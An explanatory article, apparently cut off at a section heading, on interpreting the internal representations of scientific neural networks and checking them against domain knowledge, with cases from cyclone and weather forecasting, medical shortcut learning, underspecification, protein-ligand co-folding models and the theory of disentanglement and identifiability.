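# Interpretability of Learned Representations in High-Risk Science, and Their Alignment with Domain Knowledge

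## Black-box predictors, internal variables and scientific knowledge

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Its developers train it by running it on many examples and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to bring its outputs closer to a target. Scientists now use such networks to forecast storms, read medical scans and predict how molecules behave. A network computes thousands or millions of intermediate numbers between input and output, and nobody decides in advance what any of them should represent.

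Researchers who work on the interpretability of learned representations try to find out what these numbers do stand for. In the sciences they have something definite to compare them with, because a science already has variables of its own, such as pressure, force or concentration. A network's internal numbers show alignment with domain knowledge when some of them correspond, in a way that other people can test, to quantities or mechanisms that the science recognises. (In most writing on AI, "alignment" means agreement with human values. That is a different subject.)

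### From a satellite image to a pressure

Meteorologists, for example, commonly measure a tropical cyclone's strength by its central pressure, the sea-level air pressure in the middle of the storm, in hectopascals (hPa). Ordinary sea-level pressure is about 1013 hPa, and in the most violent typhoons central pressure falls below 920 hPa. Few instruments sit in the path of a storm at sea, but satellites photograph every storm. In *Digital Typhoon Dataset V3*, Kitamoto, Le Louarn and colleagues (2026) trained networks to estimate central pressure from satellite images, using 192,956 infrared images of western Pacific storms. They kept back 10,030 images from the 2024 and 2025 seasons for evaluation.

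Each image is a grid of 512 by 512 pixels, so the input is 262,144 numbers, each roughly the temperature of the cloud top or sea surface below. The best network was ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image-recognition design first trained on photographs of everyday objects. Its early layers respond to small local patterns, and later layers combine these over wider areas until the whole image is reduced to 512 numbers. The last layer multiplies each of these by a fixed weight and adds the results to give the predicted central pressure. The root-mean-square error on the two held-out seasons was 6.56 hPa.

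The encoder is the part of the network that turns the image into 512 numbers. Those numbers are a representation, which is what a model computes internally from an input before its final output. Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026), in *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, write this as z = g(x), where x is the image, g the encoder and z the representation. A latent factor is one coordinate of z, or one direction through it (a fixed weighted sum of coordinates), that a researcher treats as a possible variable of the storm. The definition includes directions because a network might keep something like pressure in a single coordinate, or spread it so thinly over 200 coordinates that only the right weighted sum recovers it.

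A network trained to output pressure has a direction corresponding to pressure by construction, since its last layer is a weighted sum. Looking for pressure in a network that was not trained to output it is more informative. In *Machine Learning for the Digital Typhoon Dataset*, Kitamoto, Dzik and Faure (2024) trained an encoder without pressure values. It learned only to produce similar lists of 512 numbers for two images of the same storm taken within six hours of each other, and dissimilar lists for other pairs. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network to forecast central pressure 24 hours ahead from three successive representations. Its error was 9.98 hPa, compared with 16.25 for repeating the last known pressure. A network given the recorded time, position and pressure instead of the images did about as well, at 10.04, and one given both the images and the pressure reached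 8.66. The 512 numbers therefore contain information about a storm's future strength, including some that its current pressure does not provide. But the second network could extract information encoded in complicated ways, so its success does not show that any single direction in the representation corresponds to a physical quantity.

A physical quantity is a measurable variable of the system, with a name and a unit. Physical models consist almost entirely of such quantities. The Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses equations of physics to step winds, temperatures and pressures forward in time, and a meteorologist can stop the calculation anywhere and read off the wind over Manila in metres per second. *MODIS Thermal Infrared Sounding (MOTIS)* (2026) describes a method that measures from a satellite how warm the air in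 a cyclone's eye is, and converts that warmth into a central pressure. The conversion works because warm air is lighter, so a warm column presses less on the sea beneath it. If the answer looks wrong, an instrument dropped from an aircraft can check the temperature separately from the pressure. Coordinate 37 of a ResNet can't be checked this way, at least until somebody works out what it tracks.

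The same gap exists in models whose inputs and outputs are all physical quantities. GraphCast, a global AI weather model, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts its state six hours ahead. Between input and output, it holds 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points around the globe and recomputes them through 16 layers (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*). Unlike the inputs and outputs, these roughly 21 million numbers per layer have no names or units.

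Some models are black boxes because their owners keep them secret, but most scientific ones are open to inspection and too large to follow. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, compare them to a pseudo-random number generator, which a person could work through by hand in principle but not in practice. They also argue that learned models differ from classical ones only in size. This is partly right, since Newton's law of gravity also contains a constant that had to come from data. But physicists know that this constant sets the strength of gravity, and they can tell how changing it would change an orbit. They don't have that knowledge about the constants in a model with millions of them fitted to data.

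### R² and distribution shift

An error of 6.56 hPa is hard to judge without knowing how much storms differ from one another. Researchers therefore often report R², the share of variance explained:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

Suppose four storms have true pressures of 1000, 980, 960 and 940 hPa, and a model predicts 995, 985, 955 and 950. The true pressures have a mean of 970 and deviate from it by 30, 10, −10 and −30, and the squares of these deviations add up to 2000. The model's errors are −5, 5, −5 and 10, with squares adding up to 175, so R² is 1 − 175/2000, or about 0.91. A perfect model scores 1, one that always predicts 970 scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The score depends on the spread of the sample, so the same four errors on storms of 1000, 998, 996 and 994 hPa would give an R² of −7.75. In the first sample, the model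 scores 0.91 even though its prediction for the strongest storm, which matters most, is off by 10 hPa.

*EarthAlign* (2026) compares recorded cyclone central pressures with several estimates based on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather on a global grid. Reading the lowest sea-level pressure straight off the grid gives an R² of 0.52. A linear correction raises this to 0.64, so part of the shortfall was an error of scale or offset. Two neural networks take in the same weather data, and a weighted sum of each network's internal values reaches 0.76 for one and 0.77 for the other. The learned representations thus predict recorded pressure better than ERA5's own pressure variable does, presumably because a global grid is too coarse to capture the small core of a storm.

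Any such score describes only the data used to compute it. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, is routine in satellite work. The main infrared channel of the first Himawari weather satellites covered wavelengths from 10.5 to 12.5 micrometres, while that of the current ones covers a narrow band around 11.2. Storms also spin in opposite directions north and south of the equator. A model that scores well on data from one generation of satellites or one hemisphere may not score well on data from another.

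### Three things called interpretability

Some interpretability methods explain a single output by its inputs. For the typhoon network, a saliency map shows how strongly the predicted pressure would respond to a slight change in each pixel. Shapley values, borrowed from game theory, divide a prediction among the inputs by averaging what each input adds over every possible order of adding them. The resulting picture might highlight the ring around the eye. That shows where the influence comes from, but a network that computes the temperature of the eye could produce much the same picture as one that computes the roundness of the ring. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) are enthusiastic about these methods, but warn in *Explainable AI* that not every such map is an explanation.

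Another approach is to design a model that people can read from the start. The designer may fit a short formula instead of a network, or build a known symmetry into the network's structure. Gambhir and colleagues explain that a model simple enough to read is less expressive, meaning that it can represent fewer functions, and the true one may not be among them.

Interpreting learned representations means reading the internal variables of a trained network. A researcher tests whether some direction among the 512 numbers follows the temperature of the eye, and perhaps whether altering the network along that direction changes the prediction in the way expected from physics. Liu and colleagues observe that interpretability research in weather and climate science has mostly related outputs to inputs, which does not directly reveal how a model organises physical information internally.

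Many physicists use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, but Gambhir and colleagues use the first for understanding a model's structure and the second for connecting that structure to domain knowledge. In their account, interpretability always comes first, because one has to identify a component or behaviour of a model before matching it to anything.

### Forms of domain knowledge

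Domain knowledge is what a science has established about a system. Its simplest form is measured quantities, such as central pressure and maximum sustained wind. Conservation laws restrict which combinations of quantities can occur. For example, a wind field that accumulates air without a source is wrong, however well it fits the observations. Yao and colleagues write such constraints as P(y) = 0, where y is the list of physical quantities.

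A causal mechanism determines how one quantity responds when another changes. Low pressure at the centre of a cyclone draws air inward, and the Earth's rotation deflects it into a spiral. The deflection weakens towards the equator, so a storm at low latitude needs stronger winds to sustain the same drop in pressure. Someone who knows this mechanism can predict the wind in a storm unlike any on record, which they could not do from a table of past storms.

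Such tables are curated catalogues, which are also a form of domain knowledge. The main one for cyclones is IBTrACS, an international archive that combines storm records from many agencies. Yao and colleagues used it to help compile a dataset of 3,928 cyclones from 1980 to 2024.

The catalogue intensities are themselves estimates. The Japanese and Australian agencies both use the Dvorak method, in which an analyst judges a storm's intensity from its cloud patterns in satellite images, though they differ in the details. A network that predicts catalogue pressures from satellite images may therefore be reproducing, in part, what analysts read off similar images. In the 2024 version of the typhoon dataset, 78.8% of the images carried values interpolated between catalogue entries. Agencies also differ in how they measure wind, with some averaging it over one minute and others over ten. Established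 formulas can be opaque as well. Gambhir and colleagues give the example of the standard curves for the density of dark matter around galaxies, where astronomers understand the parameters but cannot explain the shape.

### What makes an application high-risk

An application is high-risk when its errors can cause severe or irreversible harm. The risk is greater when most of the harm comes from rare, extreme cases, for which training data are scarce, or when feedback comes too late to correct the model or never comes.

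People decide whether to evacuate based on storm forecasts, and the worst storms are the rarest. Fewer than 1% of the samples in the typhoon dataset lie below 920 hPa, and the network's errors are largest there. A regime is a range of conditions in which a system behaves in a characteristic way. Yao and colleagues separate moderate from intense cyclones at 980 hPa, about where eyes become common in infrared images. Vinuesa and colleagues write that AI models tend to fit the frequent regimes and miss the rare ones.

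Another problem in medicine is missing feedback on errors. If a network misses an early tumour on a scan, the patient goes home, and the mistake may surface a year later at another hospital, whose doctors have no reason to tell the network's developers.

In drug safety, a clinical trial can be too small to reveal a model's mistake. If a model clears a compound that injures the liver of one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has only about a one-in-four chance of including a case.

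Competent operators keep a chemical reactor away from dangerous states, so its records contain almost no examples of the conditions in which a wrong control command could start a runaway reaction. Once such a reaction starts, there may be only minutes to stop it.

### AI weather forecasting in operation

Learned models have gone furthest into routine use in forecasting. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that ECMWF made its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) operational on 25 February 2025, after more than a year of test running. A corrected version followed in August to fix a fault in the precipitation forecasts. On 1 July, ECMWF (2025) had already added an ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes.

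Both systems are still running. ECMWF (2026) moved them to a second version on 12 May 2026, the same day it upgraded the physics-based IFS, which continues to run alongside them. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), published on 4 December, describes the ensemble as operational and introduces an experimental offshoot that forecasts up to six weeks ahead. Skill at that range comes largely from events that happen a few times a year, so one year of forecasts is too little to judge it, and ECMWF kept 2007 to 2011 out of training for testing. A prototype described in ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) moves further from physical variables. Ordinary forecasts, physical or learned, start from an estimate of the present atmosphere in named quantities, but the prototype's encoder maps raw observations directly into a representation, from which the model produces its forecast.

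*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the US National Hurricane Center began using a Google DeepMind model in its official forecasts in 2025. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, conventional models first pointed to Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore. One hurricane is weak evidence, but the model's record over the season also supports its accuracy. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reported in September that the model had so far that year predicted storm tracks more accurately than all other publicly available guidance and the centre's own forecasts.

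Accuracy at this level is a strong argument for using such models, however they work internally. ECMWF's experience complicates that argument a little. In the version of AIFS that ran until May 2026, vertical air motion was too strong at the top of the atmosphere, and the Hadley circulation, the large-scale overturning of air between the equator and the subtropics, did not form properly. Version 2 corrected both problems, but ECMWF noted in its newsletter that these corrections "did not translate directly into better verification scores".

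## How accurate models fail when conditions change

Developers usually estimate a model's accuracy on held-out data, which they set aside before training but which comes from the same source as the training data. A model that relies on a pattern found only in that source will still score well, because the held-out data contains the pattern too. Many different models may also fit the data equally well, in which case developers can't use the score to distinguish them. And the held-out data may contain few or none of the rare events that matter most.

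Researchers can find some of these faults by testing the model on different data, and others by explaining its outputs in terms of its inputs. The case for inspecting internal variables is strongest for faults that neither method would reveal.

### Shortcuts in medical data

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but is not the mechanism of interest. In a well-known example from the 1990s, US researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. The most accurate was a neural network with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. Another model consisted of readable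 rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

The rule linking asthma to lower risk was true of the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. But a hospital that sent these patients home because of their low predicted risk would have removed the care that kept the risk low. The researchers suspected that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody had found, so they decided not to use it on patients.

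Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, returned to the problem with colleagues in 2015. They used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients and a model that adds up a separate curve for each patient characteristic, plus some terms for pairs of characteristics. A doctor can see from each curve how much risk that characteristic adds. The model's AUC was about 0.86, slightly better than that of the opaque methods they tried, and the asthma effect was visible and could be removed if necessary.

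More records from the same hospitals would not have exposed this fault, because asthmatic patients would have tended to survive in those records too. Explaining the output in terms of the inputs was enough to expose it, without examining internal variables, because asthma was a named input and any doctor who saw its effect would have objected.

In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Like many teams at the time, they took positive images from one collection and negative images from another. The AUC was about 0.99 on held-out images from the same collections, but between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from other hospitals. Maps of the influential pixels highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the letters radiographers use to mark left and right. The letters and edges differed between the collections, so they indicated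 where an image came from, which in the training data was nearly equivalent to the diagnosis.

Here, ordinary testing on images from elsewhere was enough to reveal the problem, and the pixel maps then helped to explain the drop in performance. Testing elsewhere would have worked less well for the pneumonia model, because the asthma pattern holds in every hospital that treats asthmatic patients aggressively and fails only when someone acts on the prediction. Models can also learn shortcuts from satellite images. Yao and colleagues report that general-purpose image models rely on visual cues that stop working for intense cyclones.

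### Underspecification

A dataset underspecifies a model when many different settings of its parameters fit the data equally well but give different predictions elsewhere. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, described the problem in 2020 and illustrated it with a textbook model of an epidemic. Let S be the share of people who can still catch the disease and I the share who are infected. Infected people pass the disease on at a rate β and recover at a rate γ, so that

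dI/dt = βSI − γI

In the first weeks almost everyone is susceptible, so S is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − γ, the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. Early case counts therefore determine only the difference between the two rates. Suppose β is 0.3 per day and γ is 0.1, so that people stay infectious for ten days on average. Infections then double every three and a half days. They double just as fast if β is 0.6 and γ is 0.4, so that people stay infectious for two and a half days. But the share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = β/γ. This share is 30% in the first case and 6% in the second. A hospital planner who picked the wrong fit would be off by a factor of about five, and more early case counts would not reveal the error.

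An epidemiologist can choose between two equally good fits by measuring how long patients stay infectious, because γ represents a real quantity. The parameters of a neural network usually don't, so researchers can't use an outside measurement to determine which fit is right. This is perhaps the clearest reason to want internal variables that correspond to known quantities.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer relative of ResNet-18, on the same photographs, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies classified about 76% of ordinary test images correctly, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged about 20%, and the standard deviation was more than twenty times as large. Networks that detect diabetic eye disease also differed more from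 one another on images from a type of camera missing from their training data than on images from camera types included in it.

Ordinary testing exposes this kind of failure once someone knows which condition to vary. When no one does, an easy substitute is to train several copies of the model and compare their predictions. If the copies disagree, the training data were not enough to determine the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because copies trained on the same data can share the same mistake.

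### Training without strong cyclones

A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. Nobody can test a forecast model on a real one in advance, so Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial ones by withholding strong storms from a model's training data in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained one version of the AI weather model FourCastNet from scratch on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, after removing every time step in which sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This removed a quarter of the data and, roughly, all cyclones of Category 3 and above on the five-category hurricane scale. They trained a second version on all the data, and a third after removing the same number of time steps, chosen at random from those without strong storms. They trained five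 copies of each version, with different random starting parameters.

The test storms were the 20 cyclones of 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 dropped below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. The two versions trained on strong storms forecast the test storms' development fairly well, though their forecasts were somewhat too weak. Forecasts from the version trained without strong storms barely went below 980 hPa. When a storm was already stronger than any in its training data, this version forecast that the storm would weaken. Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours in 2023, but every forecast from this version had Lee weakening at first and staying above 980 hPa for five days.

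Yet the same version did about as well as the others on global weather, storm tracks and weak cyclones. A test on strong storms alone reveals the fault at once, but Sun and colleagues could run it only because they had withheld those storms from training. A forecaster facing a storm stronger than any on record has no comparable storms on which to test a model.

Checking the forecasts against known physics would not have singled out the faulty version either. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds around a cyclone approximately satisfy gradient-wind balance:

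g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, Z the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the speed of the wind circling it, and f a term for the Earth's rotation that depends on latitude. The left side is the inward force from the pressure difference, and the right side is the sum of the centrifugal and Coriolis forces. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from the fully trained version violated this balance about as badly as those from the version trained without strong storms. Checking the forecasts against this balance would therefore have flagged both models without showing which of them could forecast a Category 5 storm.

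Sun and colleagues also removed strong storms from the training data one ocean at a time, and these versions did much better. For 3 of the 13 test storms in the western Pacific, the version trained without strong storms from that region roughly matched the fully trained one. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics remained in every training set but did not help, presumably because a different mechanism drives them. FourCastNet could therefore apply what it learned about strong cyclones in one ocean to another, but it could not learn about strong cyclones from weak ones.

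Internal variables might help explain this pattern. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) found a direction inside GraphCast that responds to cyclones in all major ocean basins. A researcher could feed in simulated storms and check whether such a direction still tracks intensity beyond the training range, though they could also use the same storms to test the forecasts directly.

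### Record-breaking weather

Real records offer a larger sample. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026; first posted August 2025) compares the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, the high-resolution single forecast from ECMWF's physics-based system. It counts as a record any value more extreme than every ERA5 value for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring grid cells.

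The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all weather over land, but HRES did better on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it is for). The AI forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a soft cap on the forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data. The AI models also tended to predict the same records, so comparing several of them would have given a forecaster little warning of the errors.

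In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison was unfair. The AI models in it are trained to minimise squared error, and the forecast that does so is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the local record is 40 °C, and the temperature in four days has a 90% chance of being 36 °C and a 10% chance of being 42 °C. The average is 36.6 °C. A model that issues this forecast will miss the record every time, even if it has the probabilities right. HRES is a single simulation, so it can forecast 42 °C. Scoring the models only on days when a record fell therefore makes the averaging model look bad, and it looks worse for bigger records.

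Wessel and colleagues therefore compared models that produce a range of forecasts. In 2022, 39% to 45% of heat records over land exceeded all 50 forecasts in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for an operational version of GenCast, another Google model. A simple statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's figure to between 9% and 16%, so much of its deficit on this measure was a bias that weather services routinely remove. The AI models still gave better probabilities for records than the corrected ensemble did.

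The results depend a good deal on the reference data. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022, but only about half of them are also records in ECMWF's operational analysis. The AI models clearly outperformed the physics-based ensemble when scored against the operational analysis. The results were mixed against ERA5, with the ensemble ahead on some scores. The AI models did better again when scored against measurements from 5,778 weather stations.

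Averaging probably accounts for much of the gap Zhang and colleagues found, but perhaps not all of it. The gap was largest in forecasts for the next day or two, when the outcome is least uncertain and averaging should matter least. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation. A heat record in one place may also be ordinary weather elsewhere, in which case the model has trained on similar conditions. Sun and colleagues make this point about unprecedented events in general.

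Newer models have improved on cyclones too, though unevenly. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three probabilistic AI models on a total of 178 cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave better probabilities for a storm's location than the physics-based ensemble in about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored. Its peak winds were still too weak, while the physics-based ensemble's stayed within 10% of the reference. The training data may be part of the cause, since ERA5 understates cyclone winds. FGN and GenCast were trained further on ECMWF's operational analyses, which contain stronger winds, but their intensities remained close to ERA5's. When Chalumeau and colleagues removed this overall difference in strength, wind and pressure varied together in the forecasts much as they do in the operational analyses. A model can therefore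 reproduce the relationship between two physical quantities and still get their size wrong. Ordinary verification was enough to find this because the study scored peak wind separately.

### Altered binding sites

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein, the binding site, where electric charges and hydrogen bonds hold them in place. Co-folding models predict the three-dimensional structure of a protein together with the small molecule bound to it, called the ligand. On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 places the ligand within 2 ångströms (two ten-millionths of a millimetre) of its measured position in about 81% of cases. The best earlier learned method did so in 38%. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested whether this accuracy depends on the forces that hold the ligand in place.

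Researchers began with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. Eleven of its amino acids touch the ATP. In one test, the researchers replaced all eleven with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts. In another, they used phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the binding pocket. In a third, they replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity. They gave the altered sequences to AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. The models mostly kept placing ATP in or near the original pocket, sometimes with overlapping atoms. Three of the four did the same with MEK1, a protein complex that was not in their training data.

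Masters and colleagues then applied the three changes to 285 known complexes, using AlphaFold 3 alone. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, the model placed the ligand correctly in 78% of the unaltered complexes. After the changes, it still put the ligand in the same place in 42% to 52%.

Masters and colleagues ran physical simulations of the altered CDK2 to find out where the ligand should have gone. ATP stayed bound 61% of the time in the natural pocket, 42% with glycine, and never with phenylalanine or dissimilar residues. The glycine test is therefore much weaker evidence against the models than the other two, since a model that leaves ATP in that pocket is not clearly wrong. The simulations also weaken a result in the models' favour. When the researchers attached a methyl group, a small cluster of atoms that weakens binding, to a glucose ligand in another protein, Chai-1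 moved the ligand out of its pocket immediately. They describe this as the expected response, but in their simulation the ligand stayed bound 81% of the time after one methyl group and only 6% after two.

Testing the models on more natural complexes would not have exposed the fault, because the ligand in a natural complex sits in a pocket that fits it. The test needed inputs for which the chemically correct answer is different. Designing it required domain knowledge, but did not require looking inside the models. The same approach works outside biology, for instance on a transformer that predicts planetary orbits accurately without recovering the force of gravity.

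Masters and colleagues suspect the inputs are the cause. Co-folding models usually receive an alignment, a list of related protein sequences from many organisms, along with the sequence itself. Changing eleven amino acids barely affects which relatives a database search returns, so much of the input stays the same. *AlphaInterp* (Feldman and Skolnick, 2026) introduced harmful mutations into 400 proteins, without ligands, and recorded AlphaFold 3's internal representations at four stages. The predicted structures and the representations changed little until more than 40% of the amino acids were different. Without the alignment, the predictions were already badly wrong at 10%.

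This inspection showed that the insensitivity depends on the alignment and arises well before the final step that produces atomic coordinates. That finding is useful to a developer who wants to repair the model, but less useful to a user deciding whether to trust a prediction, because the insensitivity was already visible in the outputs.

Newer predictors still have this problem. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 are about equally limited in predicting how much a strongly disruptive mutation deforms a protein. In *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, Hasyim (2026) sampled the range of structures that Boltz-2 can produce, including rare ones. The model reproduced physically reasonable shape changes but was biased towards states close to crystal structures in its training data, which Hasyim takes as a sign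 of both learned physics and memorisation.

A benchmark can hide memorisation if it includes cases from a model's training data. In *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Boltz-1 on 253 complexes from drug receptor families absent from its training data. Most of the team works at Schrödinger, which sells physics-based software for the same task. Boltz-2 did better on the full set, but it had been trained on 73 of the complexes, and most of the improvement came from those. On the other 180, the two models did not differ significantly. The team found this with ordinary testing, by scoring the complexes in Boltz-2's training data separately from the rest. Confidence scores were low whenever the model put a ligand in the wrong pocket, which is more reassuring than the result for altered binding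 sites. But these receptors were natural, and the scores may not work on engineered proteins.

A learned model can lose accuracy when conditions change and still be more accurate than physics-based alternatives. *BoltzOmics*, published in July 2026, compares predicted with measured drug binding for four proteins and their mutants. The correlation for Boltz-2 was about 0.75 for the natural proteins and between 0.48 and 0.60 for the mutants. The best of the physics-based docking programs, which search for the position where a ligand fits best, reached about 0.40 on the mutants.

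## What it means for an internal variable to match a physical quantity

A researcher who reports that a network "encodes" central pressure may mean any of four things:

- Some function, however complicated, computes the pressure from the representation.
- A linear function does so, meaning a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant.
- One coordinate follows the pressure and nothing else. A representation is disentangled if every quantity has such a coordinate.
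- Changing that coordinate has the effect that changing the pressure would have.

The claim that some function recovers the pressure from a representation is nearly empty, because the raw pixels of a satellite image also pass this test if the image determines the pressure at all. Computation can't add information to a signal, so a representation holds at most what the pixels hold. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), the representations that the language model BERT computes provably contain the same information about any task as the original sentence, yet are far more useful in practice. The information is easier to extract from them, just as a message is easier to read in plain text than in encrypted form. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) therefore defines information relative to the functions allowed for extracting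 it, with R² as a special case. *Conditional probing* (2021) treats the choice of functions as a hypothesis about how a model encodes something. When every function is allowed, only a negative result is informative. For example, if two storms with different pressures produce the same 512-number representation, no later layer can distinguish them.

If a linear function recovers pressure from a model's internal variables, equal steps along one direction in those variables correspond to equal changes in pressure, and a simple last layer can use this information. Yao and colleagues adopt a linear standard of this kind for cyclones, which they call structural isomorphism. It requires a linear match with a small error in every regime, but does not require each quantity to have its own coordinate. A linear match does not show that the direction encodes only that quantity, or that the model uses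 the direction.

A coordinate that depends only on pressure can serve as a measuring instrument, because it changes only when the pressure does. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) defines disentanglement as one coordinate per quantity, in any order and on any smooth, invertible scale. The scale may be nonlinear, so a disentangled representation can still fail a linear test.

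A coordinate that matches pressure can be used to predict what would happen at a different pressure only if the match holds under intervention. A researcher can test this by changing the real system and observing the coordinate, or by changing the coordinate and observing the model's output. But passing such a test is weak evidence if the researcher can search without restriction for a variable to change. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) considered tests that re-encode a layer's values with an invertible function, swap part of the result between two inputs and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm there is a re-encoding that makes the two match. In one experiment, they got a perfect match from untrained language models with random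 parameters. Restricting the re-encoding to linear functions removes this problem, but false matches can still occur. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable a researcher is looking for.

### Two quantities rotated by 45 degrees

Suppose that the central pressure and the width of storms varied independently, each with a normal distribution. Let p and w be their values in standard deviations from the mean, and describe the same storms by two other numbers:

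u = (p + w)/√2 and v = (w − p)/√2

On a plot of w against p, this rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The correlation of u with p is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so R² is 0.5 and u alone explains half the variance in pressure. It also explains half the variance in width. The same is true of v, except that its correlation with p is negative. Together, u and v recover both quantities exactly, since p = (u − v)/√2 and w = (u + v)/√2.

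A network with coordinates u and v would pass the linear test perfectly, but neither coordinate would represent pressure alone. If someone labelled u "pressure" and raised it by 1 to see how a weaker storm would behave, they would raise p by 0.71 but also widen the storm by 0.71.

No collection of separate images could correct the label, because the description using u and v gives every image the same probability as the description using p and w. Rotating p and w into u and v leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so u and v are also independent and follow standard normal distributions. Any process that produces images from p and w can also start from u and v by first converting them back to p and w.

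Latent factors are identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine them uniquely, up to a stated class of transformations. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) lists three standard classes: reordering and rescaling, any invertible linear map, and a separate smooth function applied to each factor. In the storm example, even a learner built on the correct assumption that the quantities are independent and normally distributed can recover them only up to a rotation, so it can't identify which coordinate is the pressure.

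### The impossibility theorem

The example extends to distributions that lack the normal distribution's unusual symmetry. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this for any two or more independent quantities z₁, …, z_d with a probability density. There are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, but every coordinate of f(z) depends on every one of the original quantities (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j).

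The proof reduces every case to the rotation above. It converts each quantity to its percentile, and each percentile to the matching value of a standard normal distribution. It then rotates the result with a matrix that has no zero entries and reverses the two conversions. For example, a storm at the 84th percentile for pressure and the 50th for width becomes roughly (1, 0), which rotates to (0.71, −0.71) and converts back to the 76th and 24th percentiles. The rotation leaves the distribution of the normal values unchanged, so reversing the conversions restores the original distribution.

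Because an unsupervised method learns only from the images, it returns the same representation whether the underlying variables are z or f(z). That representation must therefore be entangled with respect to at least one of them.

The theorem covers arbitrary data and arbitrary learners. Real images may have structure that favours one description, and a method with a suitable inductive bias (a tendency towards some functions when the data leave several open) might find it. Locatello and colleagues tested whether six methods then in use had such a bias. All were variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them, with added terms meant to encourage disentanglement. The team trained each method on seven sets of simple images with known factors, using six settings and 50 random starting points for each setting, which produced more than 12,000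 models.

The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest. No measure that could be computed without labels, such as reconstruction error, reliably identified the well-disentangled models. Settings chosen for their success on one dataset did at least as well as a random choice on another dataset only 59% of the time. A scientist with unlabelled data might train a well-disentangled model and have no way to recognise it. The study also found no evidence that better disentanglement reduces the number of examples needed for later tasks, but that result is weaker because the models rarely disentangled the factors well.

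### What restores identifiability

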